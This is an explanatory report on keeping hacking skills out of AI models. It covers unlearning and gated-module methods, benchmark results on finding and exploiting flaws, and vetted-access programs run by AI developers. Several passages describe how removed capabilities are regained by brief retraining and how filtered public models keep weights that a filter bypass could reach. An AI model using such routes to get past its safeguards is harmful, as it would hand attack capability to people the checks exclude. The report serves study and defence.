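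To measure resistance to tampering, the researchers trained each finished model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as a model with nothing removed. The table shows how much text this took for the 1.03-billion-parameter models. It also shows the harm to biology knowledge, measured as the increase in loss on biology questions before this retraining.

| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Increase in biology loss |
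|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering, and DETER did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than RMU or token filtering. Its advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. RMU showed no such growth.

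Yet 2.09 million tokens is only about a million and a half words, or 0.01% of what the model read during its original training. Anyone with the weights and a modest collection of medical papers could undo the removal. DETER held up slightly better on medical questions than on text prediction. When Glarou and Jaggi trained the models for longer, DETER's model still did worse on those questions than the one with document filtering, but by the end it was no more resistant to relearning than the one with token filtering.

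For an open-weight model, DETER raises the obstacle from trivial to small. If its advantage kept growing with model size, the obstacle could become serious in a leading model, but nobody has tested that. Glarou and Jaggi caution that their results don't establish the same trend for larger models, other subjects or truly hazardous abilities.

### Modules that an operator can switch off

Filtering and DETER also take the knowledge away from defenders, unless the developer trains another model for them. Roland and colleagues designed their removable modules to avoid that second training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), is named for gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model's weights. GRAM routes each correction according to the subject of the text.

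Before training, the developer adds small modules to every layer, next to the large core that handles everything else. The developer also labels the training text by subject. The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules, each a tenth as wide as the matching part of the core. The modules were for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

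When the model trains on a security text, the core and the security module process it, and the other three modules are not used. Training always updates the security module but updates the core only half the time, so most knowledge specific to security ends up in the module. On ordinary text, training updates the core. In a fifth of those batches, it also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

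Once the model is in use, each layer computes

output = core(*x*) + *m* × security(*x*)

where *x* is what the layer receives. The operator sets *m* to 1 for a user with permission and to 0 for everyone else. At 0, the weights in the security module play no part in the answer, so no wording of the request can bring them into use.

Choosing how often security texts correct the core involves a trade-off, because correcting it more often makes the model better at everything, including the topics it is supposed to lose. Roland and colleagues found this in a smaller experiment with children's stories, in which they varied the frequency from never to always. They reported the results as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.7 on a subject means that the model predicts text about it as well as an ordinary model did after 70% of its training. On the removed topics, the ratio rose from 0.69 when security-style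 texts never corrected the core to 0.89 when they always did.

#### The cybersecurity results

The security module learned from about 40 million tokens of academic papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems, and the core learned from 16 billion tokens. With the module off, the model got worse at predicting security papers. As the researchers raised *m* from 0 to 1, its predictions of those papers gradually improved to about the level of an ordinary model. Its performance on other text stayed the same throughout.

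Most of the other results, including the close match with filtering, are averages over several subjects. In the 800-million-parameter model, brief retraining recovered about as little of the removed knowledge with a module off as after filtering, but it mostly reversed an unlearning method the team tried for comparison. In the tests with up to five billion parameters, the model kept virology and lost three other subjects, including cybersecurity. Larger models fell further behind an ordinary model on the lost subjects, as they did with filtering.

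These results provide little evidence about hacking. In one demonstration by Roland and colleagues, removing the module made the model worse at predicting words such as "attack" and "misclassify" in a security sentence. But that sentence is about tricking a machine-learning model into labeling things wrongly, which has little to do with exploiting a memory flaw. The core was also trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, so a larger model built this way might lose the vocabulary of security research and still detect the missing length check in Lettertray.

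#### Cost and limits

A developer has to train five models to offer five versions by filtering, one with none of the four subjects and four with one each. GRAM produces all five in a single run that uses as much compute as training one ordinary model. The operator can switch the four modules on and off independently, so the same run gives 16 combinations. This would suit access tiers, because a penetration tester could have the security module without the virology one.

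GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are missing. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half the training text of a 400-million-parameter model, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. They suspect that once a module has specialized, unlabeled text on its subject mostly changes that module anyway. No developer could label every discussion of software flaws on the internet, so this advantage may matter more than the saving in cost.

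A developer can't use the ratio of 0.60 to judge how much dangerous ability remains. In small models, much of the skill of predicting any specialist paper is probably just skill with language, which the core should keep. A ratio this high therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the method removes knowledge poorly.

A simpler approach did about as well as GRAM in the main test. The team trained a model without the four subjects, then added each one as a small attachment (an adapter). Adapters did worse than GRAM when the operator switched on several at once or when labels were missing. Neither approach has been tested with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and this training could strengthen or weaken the separation. GRAM would also complicate training a leading model, which the model's developer may not want.

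### A password inside the model

*SUDOLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) controls access without separating the knowledge. It trains a finished model to answer questions on the restricted subject if the request includes a secret key, and to refuse otherwise. The key is a string of ten random tokens that an approved user puts in front of the request.

The researchers tested this on questions that patients had asked doctors and on facts about invented authors, but not on security. On the medical questions, a version of Llama 3 chose correctly between answering and refusing 99.8% of the time, and its general abilities hardly changed. The model also refused every time the researchers tried wrong keys of various lengths.

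SudoLM requires much less training than GRAM because it works on an existing model. But for anyone without the key, it amounts to a trained refusal. The knowledge remains throughout the weights, where a jailbreak or further training might reach it, and guessing random keys does little to test that risk. SudoLM also has no security module that a developer could delete before publishing the weights.

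SudoLM's key is also a weak way to control access because all approved users share it. One careless user could open the restricted subject to anyone, and the developer would have to retrain the model to change the key. The key also allows only two levels of access. With GRAM, the operator could turn off the module for one account without affecting anyone else. A hosted service can likewise restrict one account with its safety classifiers, so it has little need for a secret key. SudoLM makes more sense for copies of a model that run on a customer's own machines.

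### Answering questions and finding flaws

Li and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions so that other researchers could measure progress automatically. They believe a low score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine what it knows into an attack.

A low score on a test of security knowledge can reflect general damage to the model, which a developer could mistake for successful removal. Random guessing among four answers is right 25% of the time. After plain gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B was right only 13.9% of the time on attack techniques, so it must have had trouble answering questions as well as recalling facts. Its score for fluent writing also fell from 5.6 to 1.0 on a ten-point scale.

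Some skills can also survive without showing in the average score. Lang and colleagues still found some proficiency in "collection", the stage at which an intruder gathers data from the victim's systems, in the version of Llama-3-8B that scored 16.8%. The version that scored 50.1% retained most of its knowledge of reconnaissance.

Multiple-choice tests can also understate how well unlearning works. Sondej and Yang found that one form of unlearning strongly prevented a model from recalling a harmful answer but not from recognizing it in a list. The method would have failed a multiple-choice test, even though an attacker who needed the model to supply the answer would have got less help.

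Finding and exploiting a flaw is a different task from answering multiple-choice questions. A model working on Lettertray can read the code, build a file, watch whether the program crashes and try again. It might look up a fact it has lost or rediscover it by experiment. Another model might name every stage of an attack but never produce a file that crashes anything. Multiple-choice scores are therefore a poor substitute for tests of finding or exploiting flaws. They are most useful for catching failed removal, because a model that answers attack questions as well as before still has the knowledge.

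A better experiment would test the same model before and after removal, asking it to find, trigger, exploit and repair known flaws in real programs. Removal would have worked if the model's exploits failed much more often while its repairs still worked, and if further training didn't soon reverse the result. This requires a model that can do all four tasks before removal. The small models in the filtering, DETER and GRAM experiments can't, so more informative evidence has to come from large commercial models, such as the Claude models that Anthropic trained without security tasks.

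## Commercial models trained without security tasks

In 2026 Anthropic tried two ways of limiting the hacking skills of its publicly released models. It began with Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April. Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities, which means trying to weaken those skills without weakening others. It did not describe the method or report how well it worked.

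Anthropic instead deliberately avoided training its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on cyber tasks, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July.

Active reduction works against a skill, as unlearning does, while omission only means not teaching the skill on purpose, so a model can still pick it up from other work. The omission Anthropic describes is also much narrower than the data filtering in the medical experiments. Anthropic left out security tasks, but it has not said that it removed articles about exploits from the training text, which included public web pages. Opus 5 was therefore probably trained on a good deal of text about breaking into software, but not on exercises in doing so.

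### What the tests measure

Three tests compare how well these models find and exploit flaws. Anthropic ran the tests with its safety filters off, so the scores reflect the models' own abilities.

OSS-Fuzz tests both skills. Anthropic built it from a Google project of the same name, which tests programs for bugs by feeding them huge numbers of odd inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 explains that the model receives an entry point, a piece of code that passes inputs to the program under test. The test uses about 830 entry points from 228 open-source projects. The programs are fully patched, and the model gets no hint about where a flaw might be.

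A crash caused by a memory error scores 0.2. Higher scores require more control over the program's memory, up to 1.0 for taking over the order in which the program runs its instructions. In the Lettertray case, a file that diverted the program to the attacker's commands would score 1.0. Anthropic treats any score above zero as finding a flaw. It reports one result per target and mentions no repeated trials.

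The Firefox 147 test gives the model 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found in that version of the browser. Each trial starts with one suggested category, but the model can look through the others and choose the most promising. To succeed, it must read a secret and copy it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. It gets half marks for controlling a register, one of the processor's small storage slots. Anthropic runs five trials for each category, or 250 in all. The model attacks only the JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that would confine an attack in the full browser.

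ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes it, much like an attacker who studies Lettertray's patch. Several of the engine's defenses stay on. The test awards up to 16 "flags" for steps toward an exploit, ending with the ability to run any code. Automatic checks repeat parts of the attack with memory arranged differently, so that the model can't pass by writing in an address it happened to see. Each flaw gets five uninterrupted trials and five in which the testing software prompts the model to continue if it stops early, for a total of 410 runs.

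### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The table compares Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with Mythos 5, a more capable model that Anthropic offered only to vetted partners.

| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: trials with register control or better | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
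| Firefox 147: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but exploited fewer of them. If omitting security tasks from training caused this difference, the result is close to what a developer would want. Lettertray's researcher would get nearly the best available help in finding the missing length check, while an attacker would get less help in exploiting it. In the break-even calculation, *A* would fall and most of *D* would remain. Anthropic let all users search source code for flaws with Opus 5, but its filters still blocked exploit writing. It expected those filters to trigger about 85% less often than the ones on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

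The size of the gap is uncertain. On OSS-Fuzz the two models reached the top score only 17 times between them, split 13 to 4. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven by chance about one time in 20. ExploitBench also suggests a gap, but a modest one. Opus 5 averaged 10.14 flags in the runs with urging, and Mythos 5 averaged 10.80.

Firefox 147 shows the widest gap in full exploits, but a model can reuse one easy flaw across many trials. According to *Firefox 147*, an online summary of results for the earlier Mythos Preview, that model's full-exploit rate was about 70%, but only 4.4% once Anthropic excluded the two easiest flaws. Much of the difference between 131 and 221 may therefore come from how reliably each model exploits a couple of flaws.

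The near tie in finding flaws may not mean that Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are equally skilled at it either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, a model it released in September, reports a finding rate of 78.7% on OSS-Fuzz, slightly below the rates of both older models. Yet Mythos 5.1 reached the top score on 17 targets, and produced 245 full exploits on Firefox 147 and 222 on ExploitBench. Three strong models had finding rates within two points of each other, which suggests that the test has a ceiling near 80%. If so, Mythos 5 could be better than Opus 5 at finding difficult flaws even though their rates are similar.

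It is not unusual for a model to find flaws well but exploit them poorly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills. It concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview, and that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploiting them. Opus 4.8 gained control of a register in most Firefox trials but rarely completed the exploit. Exploitation seems to be harder, so a somewhat weaker model would lag in it even if its developer had left nothing out of training.

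Weak exploitation skills make a model less useful to defenders too. Building an exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch AI partly credits this skill for Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms. The security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which of them to fix. Lettertray's maintainers wanted an exploit for the same purpose.

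### Skill that returned without security training

Anthropic trained neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 on security tasks, but Opus 5 was still better at exploitation. Full exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5 on Firefox 147, and from two to 99 on ExploitBench. Anthropic attributes the improvement to Opus 5 being more capable in general.

That explanation is plausible because writing an exploit draws on skills that developers want for other reasons. The model has to read unfamiliar code, form a guess, test it and keep going after failures. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as much stronger at checking its work and trying again until it succeeds. In one test, engineers asked it to rebuild a machine part from a drawing but gave it no way to view the drawing, so it wrote a program to extract the shape from the raw pixels. A model that can work around obstacles like that will probably also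 get further in exploiting a memory error. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees attack skills across the industry as increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and autonomy.

Comparing Opus 5 with Mythos Preview gives a rough idea of how long leaving security tasks out of training delayed dangerous cyber skills. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because it considered the model's cyber skills too dangerous for wider release. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 flags on ExploitBench in the runs with urging. Opus 5 passed that score less than four months later without training on security tasks. It remained behind on full Firefox exploits (52.4% of trials against 70.8%) and on top scores in OSS-Fuzz (four against 12). In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi expects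 the approach to provide some delay but not to work for long.

Delay can still be useful, because if defenders can use a model that is good at finding flaws for a few months before an equally cheap model becomes good at exploiting them, they can repair some of the flaws it finds. But a developer would have to decide again for each new model whether leaving out security tasks was still enough, and couldn't rely on tests of the previous model.

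### The attempt at active reduction

There is less evidence on Opus 4.7 because Anthropic has not published results for a version without the reduction. The nearest comparison is with the models released before and after it.

CyberGym measures whether a model can trigger 1,507 known software flaws, given a description of each. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 74%, Opus 4.7 on 73.1% and Opus 4.8 on 78.8%. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering, so one might have expected a higher score. Reducing the model's cyber capabilities may have prevented this. But Epoch AI suspects that strong models are already near the highest achievable score on CyberGym, which would make small differences hard to interpret.

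Other results show little sign that training limited the models' cyber skills. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 gained register control or better in 15.2% of trials. Opus 4.7 did so in 35.2%, though it completed an exploit in only 1.2%. Opus 4.8, whose training omitted security tasks instead of using reduction, gained register control or better in 68.8% of trials and completed an exploit in 8.8%. On OSS-Fuzz, however, Opus 4.7 did better at the top of the scale, scoring 0.8 on three targets, while Opus 4.8 never scored above 0.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi judged Opus 4.7's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6.

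Outside testers also found that Opus 4.7 retained considerable security skill. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it passed 48.6% of the UK institute's expert-level security tasks, compared with 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Even if the reduction had a large effect, the model could still do about half the tasks. Anthropic did not say why it moved from reduction to omission, and these results can't show which worked better.

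### Other explanations for the gap

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ in more than their security training, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, costs twice as much to use as Opus 5, and the commentator thezvi suspects that model size explains part of the gap in exploitation. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic has not disclosed Opus 5's number of parameters, architecture or training methods, so nobody outside the company can check. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits, Opus 5 stayed close to Mythos 5 when the models had two hours for each flaw but fell behind when they had six. This fits thezvi's suspicion, since it could reflect a weaker ability to keep making progress on long tasks of any kind.

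It isn't clear whether Mythos 5 had the training on security tasks that Opus 5 lacked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 doesn't mention practice on such tasks in its account of the training data or its chapter on cyber skills. To measure the effect of leaving out these tasks, Anthropic would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training included them.

Anthropic also ran most of the tests itself, and it designed the OSS-Fuzz and Firefox tests. It had a commercial interest in showing that Opus 5 was safe enough for wide release. Some of its figures are inconsistent. The Mythos 5 card lists 61.5% as the share of OSS-Fuzz targets on which Opus 4.8 found a flaw, but the Opus 4.8 card gives that figure as the share on which the model failed.

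Tests of whole attacks give mixed results. On nine challenges from CyScenarioBench, Opus 4.8 succeeded 24.4% of the time, Opus 5 33.7% and Mythos 5 47.0%. Each challenge requires a model to plan and carry out an intrusion in several stages. The security company Irregular built the test, but Anthropic ran it.

The UK institute ran its own tests on an early version of Opus 5 and found a smaller difference. In a simulated company network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos 5. In a similar network with basic defenses, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 in one attempt, further than any earlier model, but it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once they had initial access.

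These networks had outdated software, configuration mistakes and reused passwords, and nobody was defending them. An intruder there may have little need for the difficult memory exploits at which Opus 5 lagged. Many hospitals have the same weaknesses, and without Anthropic's filters, Opus 5 might threaten them about as much as Mythos 5 would.

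## How the Anthropic and OpenAI access programs work

The tests of Opus 5 suggest that leaving security tasks out of training gave limited protection against attacks on weak networks, so protection depends heavily on Anthropic's filters and on whom the company exempts from them. By autumn, Opus had overtaken Mythos 5.1, the Mythos model then available. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage intrusions, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The Mythos 5.2 model has since scored 76.3%.

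Anthropic and OpenAI both began by giving their strongest security models to a small number of organizations. Both now have published tiers with an application form, though only some tiers accept individuals.

### From chosen partners to applications

OpenAI started its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says the program is based on the principle that many kinds of defenders should get advanced capabilities, but access should grow with trust and safeguards. The announcement names 17 participating organizations, including eight banks or investment firms but no hospitals or utilities. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits, partly for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

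Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own code. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and all maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A single hospital could hardly meet that standard, but a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals might. Axios reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

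Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program for its Opus and Sonnet models, with a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes how the program worked in July. Approval lifted the blocks on "high risk dual use", such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building offensive tools, but not on work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. An incident responder and a penetration tester therefore got the same permissions, although the responder may never need to write an exploit.

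In August Anthropic also began offering Mythos 5 inside products that return only certain results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than letting users prompt the model directly. One such product, Claude Security, scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. The list could still help an attacker, who can copy an open-source program like Lettertray and submit it as their own.

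By then OpenAI had made Trusted Access part of a larger security program called Daybreak. On August 10, OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Anthropic introduced three tiers on October 6 in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

### One model under two names

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were before them. The public gets Fable, which has stricter filters, and vetted users get Mythos.

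When a model blocks a request, the user may still get an answer from a weaker one. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's Dianne Penn gave Reuters the example of a student who asks for vulnerabilities in a piece of software. Fable would refuse and the weaker Opus 4.8 would respond instead, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. Penn told Axios that the filters were deliberately conservative at launch and would catch some legitimate security work.

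Under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model, and its filters seem to reduce performance only slightly in other fields. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. But the public model still contains all of the security knowledge, so an attacker who gets a request past Fable's filter reaches the same weights as an approved Mythos user. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested let an operator keep the restricted module out of the computation altogether.

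The two names no longer clearly distinguish filtered from unfiltered access. Mythos's safeguards now vary with the user's tier, as do those of Opus and Sonnet, which have the same names for approved and ordinary users.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Users don't need approval to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts with Anthropic's public models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has the following tiers for work that the filters block. A red team is a group that attacks an organization with its permission to test its defenses.

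| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
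| Approved users | No default limit for organizations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Filters for other fields, such as biology, remain in place after approval.

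Anthropic compared the access tiers by running Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from CyScenarioBench. For a user without approval, the filters blocked all 50 at the first prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). They blocked 46 under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

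A quick check of applicants for Defense Access is easier to justify if the filters still stop most complete attacks. A criminal who got Defense Access could get the model's help with smaller steps, such as confirming that a flaw is real, but would struggle to make it run a whole intrusion. Under Red Team Access, the filters did not hinder complete attacks, so Anthropic depends much more on choosing the right applicants and noticing later misuse.

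#### Proof of identity and experience

Defense applicants prove who they are, describe their security work and accept the terms. For the ID check, Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital driver's licenses or student cards. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying on its behalf needs an ID.

For Red Team Access, the required evidence depends on the applicant. A security firm needs one of several proofs in its own name, such as a recent credit for finding a CVE, a testing accreditation like the British CHECK scheme, or full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. A smaller firm without any of these can still qualify if it meets all of the following conditions:

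- It registered as a business at least a year ago.
- It has public information about its testing services.
- It employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates.
- It can show a client reference, or a redacted contract or test report, from the past 12 months.

An in-house red team must name its leader and give its approximate size. It must also show that its company has an established security program, for example through an independent security audit or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team provides evidence of its own skill and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

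Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers by attacking them. Applicants must show that they have permission for this work and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says Glasswing members would move into this tier without new approval for current models.

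Under the October version, Anthropic could also turn away a competent and honest organization because of where it operates or whom it works for. Anthropic considers whether an organization's legal environment could let somebody force it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might repurpose the capabilities.

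#### Account security

An approved account is worth stealing, so each tier has security requirements. Defense Access currently requires multi-factor authentication, which means that signing in takes more than a password. It also limits API keys, the codes that programs use to connect to an account, to seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require Defense users to use multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. A fake login page can capture a password and a code sent by text message, but it can't use a hardware security key's response to sign in to the real site. Anthropic will also stop accepting long-lived API keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation, which lets a program identify itself without a stored key.

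Organizations with Red Team Access must already have phishing-resistant sign-in. They must also confirm that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and carry out background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. Anthropic asks organizations to attest to these measures, which provides weaker evidence than an inspection would.

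Administrators decide which employees get access. Under the two higher tiers, they can add only members of the team named in the application, and every administrator counts toward the limit on users. If the organization exceeds the limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users.

#### Monitoring and work for clients

Participants must normally let Anthropic retain data about their use so it can look for misuse. For Mythos, the default period is 30 days. Organizations with an existing exemption can use the program without retention for their own internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records on infrastructure they control, with automated monitoring there, but that option isn't generally available yet.

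Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry customers can use the program, but they must apply to Anthropic and meet its rules. By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet allow this, so the only Bedrock customers who can take part for now are those with a retention exemption.

Approval initially covers work on an organization's own systems. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval for each service it offers. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate Claude and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic also considers applications for defensive products that don't let customers direct the model or see its raw answers. It isn't yet accepting them for products that customers can prompt themselves.

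These restrictions stop an approved company from reselling access to people Anthropic never checked. They also make approval slower for firms whose main business is security work for others. Anthropic may withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, including serving clients without approval.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI has two access tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a patch works. Daybreak Red adds authorized penetration testing, exploit development and controlled vulnerability research. Users without either tier can still ask for secure code reviews, help with patches and analysis of possible threats.

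Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in what its models will do, while OpenAI's also determine which models become less restrictive. The table follows OpenAI's current overview of Daybreak.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, with an exception for some organizations | Fewer refusals |
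| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals after separate approval |

Blue users get fewer refusals only on older models, unless their organization also has Red approval. Without that approval, they face the same limits on security questions as any other customer when they use OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in its lowest tier but blocks more kinds of work. OpenAI's approach limits the harm from a wrongly admitted Blue user, but it also gives honest defenders in that tier weaker help. Admitting them therefore adds less to the left side of the break-even calculation than you would expect from their number.

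OpenAI's cyber models are versions specialized for security work. Every organization with Red approval may use GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval and a verified security setup, including a list of the internet addresses the organization will send requests from. Only organizations that already have the older GPT-5.5-Cyber can use it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API in February 2027.

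#### Identity checks and hardware keys

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security. OpenAI requires at least two secure ways to sign in, one of which must be a physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. The setting disables sign-in with passwords or with codes sent by email or text message. The applicant can start the identity check only after completing these steps, and passing it doesn't guarantee approval.

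The key has to keep its secret in the device, where nobody can copy it. When a user registers the key, it sends signed information about which model of key it is so that OpenAI can confirm it qualifies. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. These rules make it harder to take over an approved account remotely, but they also mean that an owner who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account.

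Organizations apply to OpenAI through a separate process, which any employee can start but an administrator has to approve and submit. OpenAI may ask about the organization, its security skills and its planned work. It weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last criterion lets OpenAI favor well-known organizations over equally honest ones with less influence. Anthropic lists the documents it accepts for Red Team Access, so a small firm can more easily judge its chances before applying.

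OpenAI says Daybreak isn't available in every region but doesn't name the excluded ones. It also sets no target time for decisions. Its support staff can't overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, although some applicants can try again. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

#### Using the access

After approval, an administrator turns Daybreak on for selected users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must then switch it on before making a request, or the standard filters apply. This lets a company limit reduced safeguards to staff who need them, and it lowers the chance that an approved employee gets dangerous help by accident.

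Daybreak doesn't change a customer's data retention settings. Customers who want OpenAI to keep no data have to arrange that separately. If they also want GPT-6 Cyber, they must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

Users may test other people's systems only with explicit permission, and they can't give clients access to Daybreak or build it into products for them. There is a separate partner program for companies that want to do so. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco among the security companies that can build OpenAI's capabilities into their own services.

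### Three applicants

#### A freelance bug hunter

Suppose the independent researcher who suspects a flaw in Lettertray applies to both companies. Anthropic requires a paid plan, a government ID and a description of the work. If the application succeeds, the researcher should receive Defense Access, which covers one person, in about two days. Bug bounty research counts as internal use as long as the researcher works independently and follows the bounty program's rules. This approval would not be enough for a private contract to test a client's website.

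Defense Access allows the researcher to validate vulnerabilities, which should include making a small file that crashes Lettertray. Using the crash to get a command line on the server is exploit development, and individuals can't apply for the tier that permits it. The distinction is hard to apply because, as Saebo and colleagues found, some proofs of concept are almost exploits. But it fits the official advice that bounty researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm it.

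To join OpenAI's program, the researcher may first have to buy a hardware key. Blue then reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI lists developing proof-of-concept exploits under Red, so the researcher might get less help confirming the flaw under Blue than under Anthropic's Defense Access. Neither program normally gives individuals access to its offensive tier, however good their record, though OpenAI mentions occasional exceptions.

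#### A small testing firm

A firm with six penetration testers has a better chance of getting offensive help. A single recent CVE credit in the firm's own name can serve as its proof for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Without a credit or an equivalent, a firm registered eight months ago would have to wait, even if all six testers had worked in the field for 20 years.

The limit of 75 users doesn't matter to a firm this small, but the security requirements may. The testers can't use personal laptops or accounts, and the firm has to run background checks and control its outgoing traffic. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, it receives that tier while Anthropic finishes the longer review.

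The firm also needs approval as a managed service, because it tests clients' systems rather than its own. Anthropic aims to decide on that approval in about a week. If the firm waits for Red Team approval before applying, the target times for the two reviews total about three weeks, and Red Team reviews are running late. A firm with a test booked for next Monday couldn't rely on having the new access by then.

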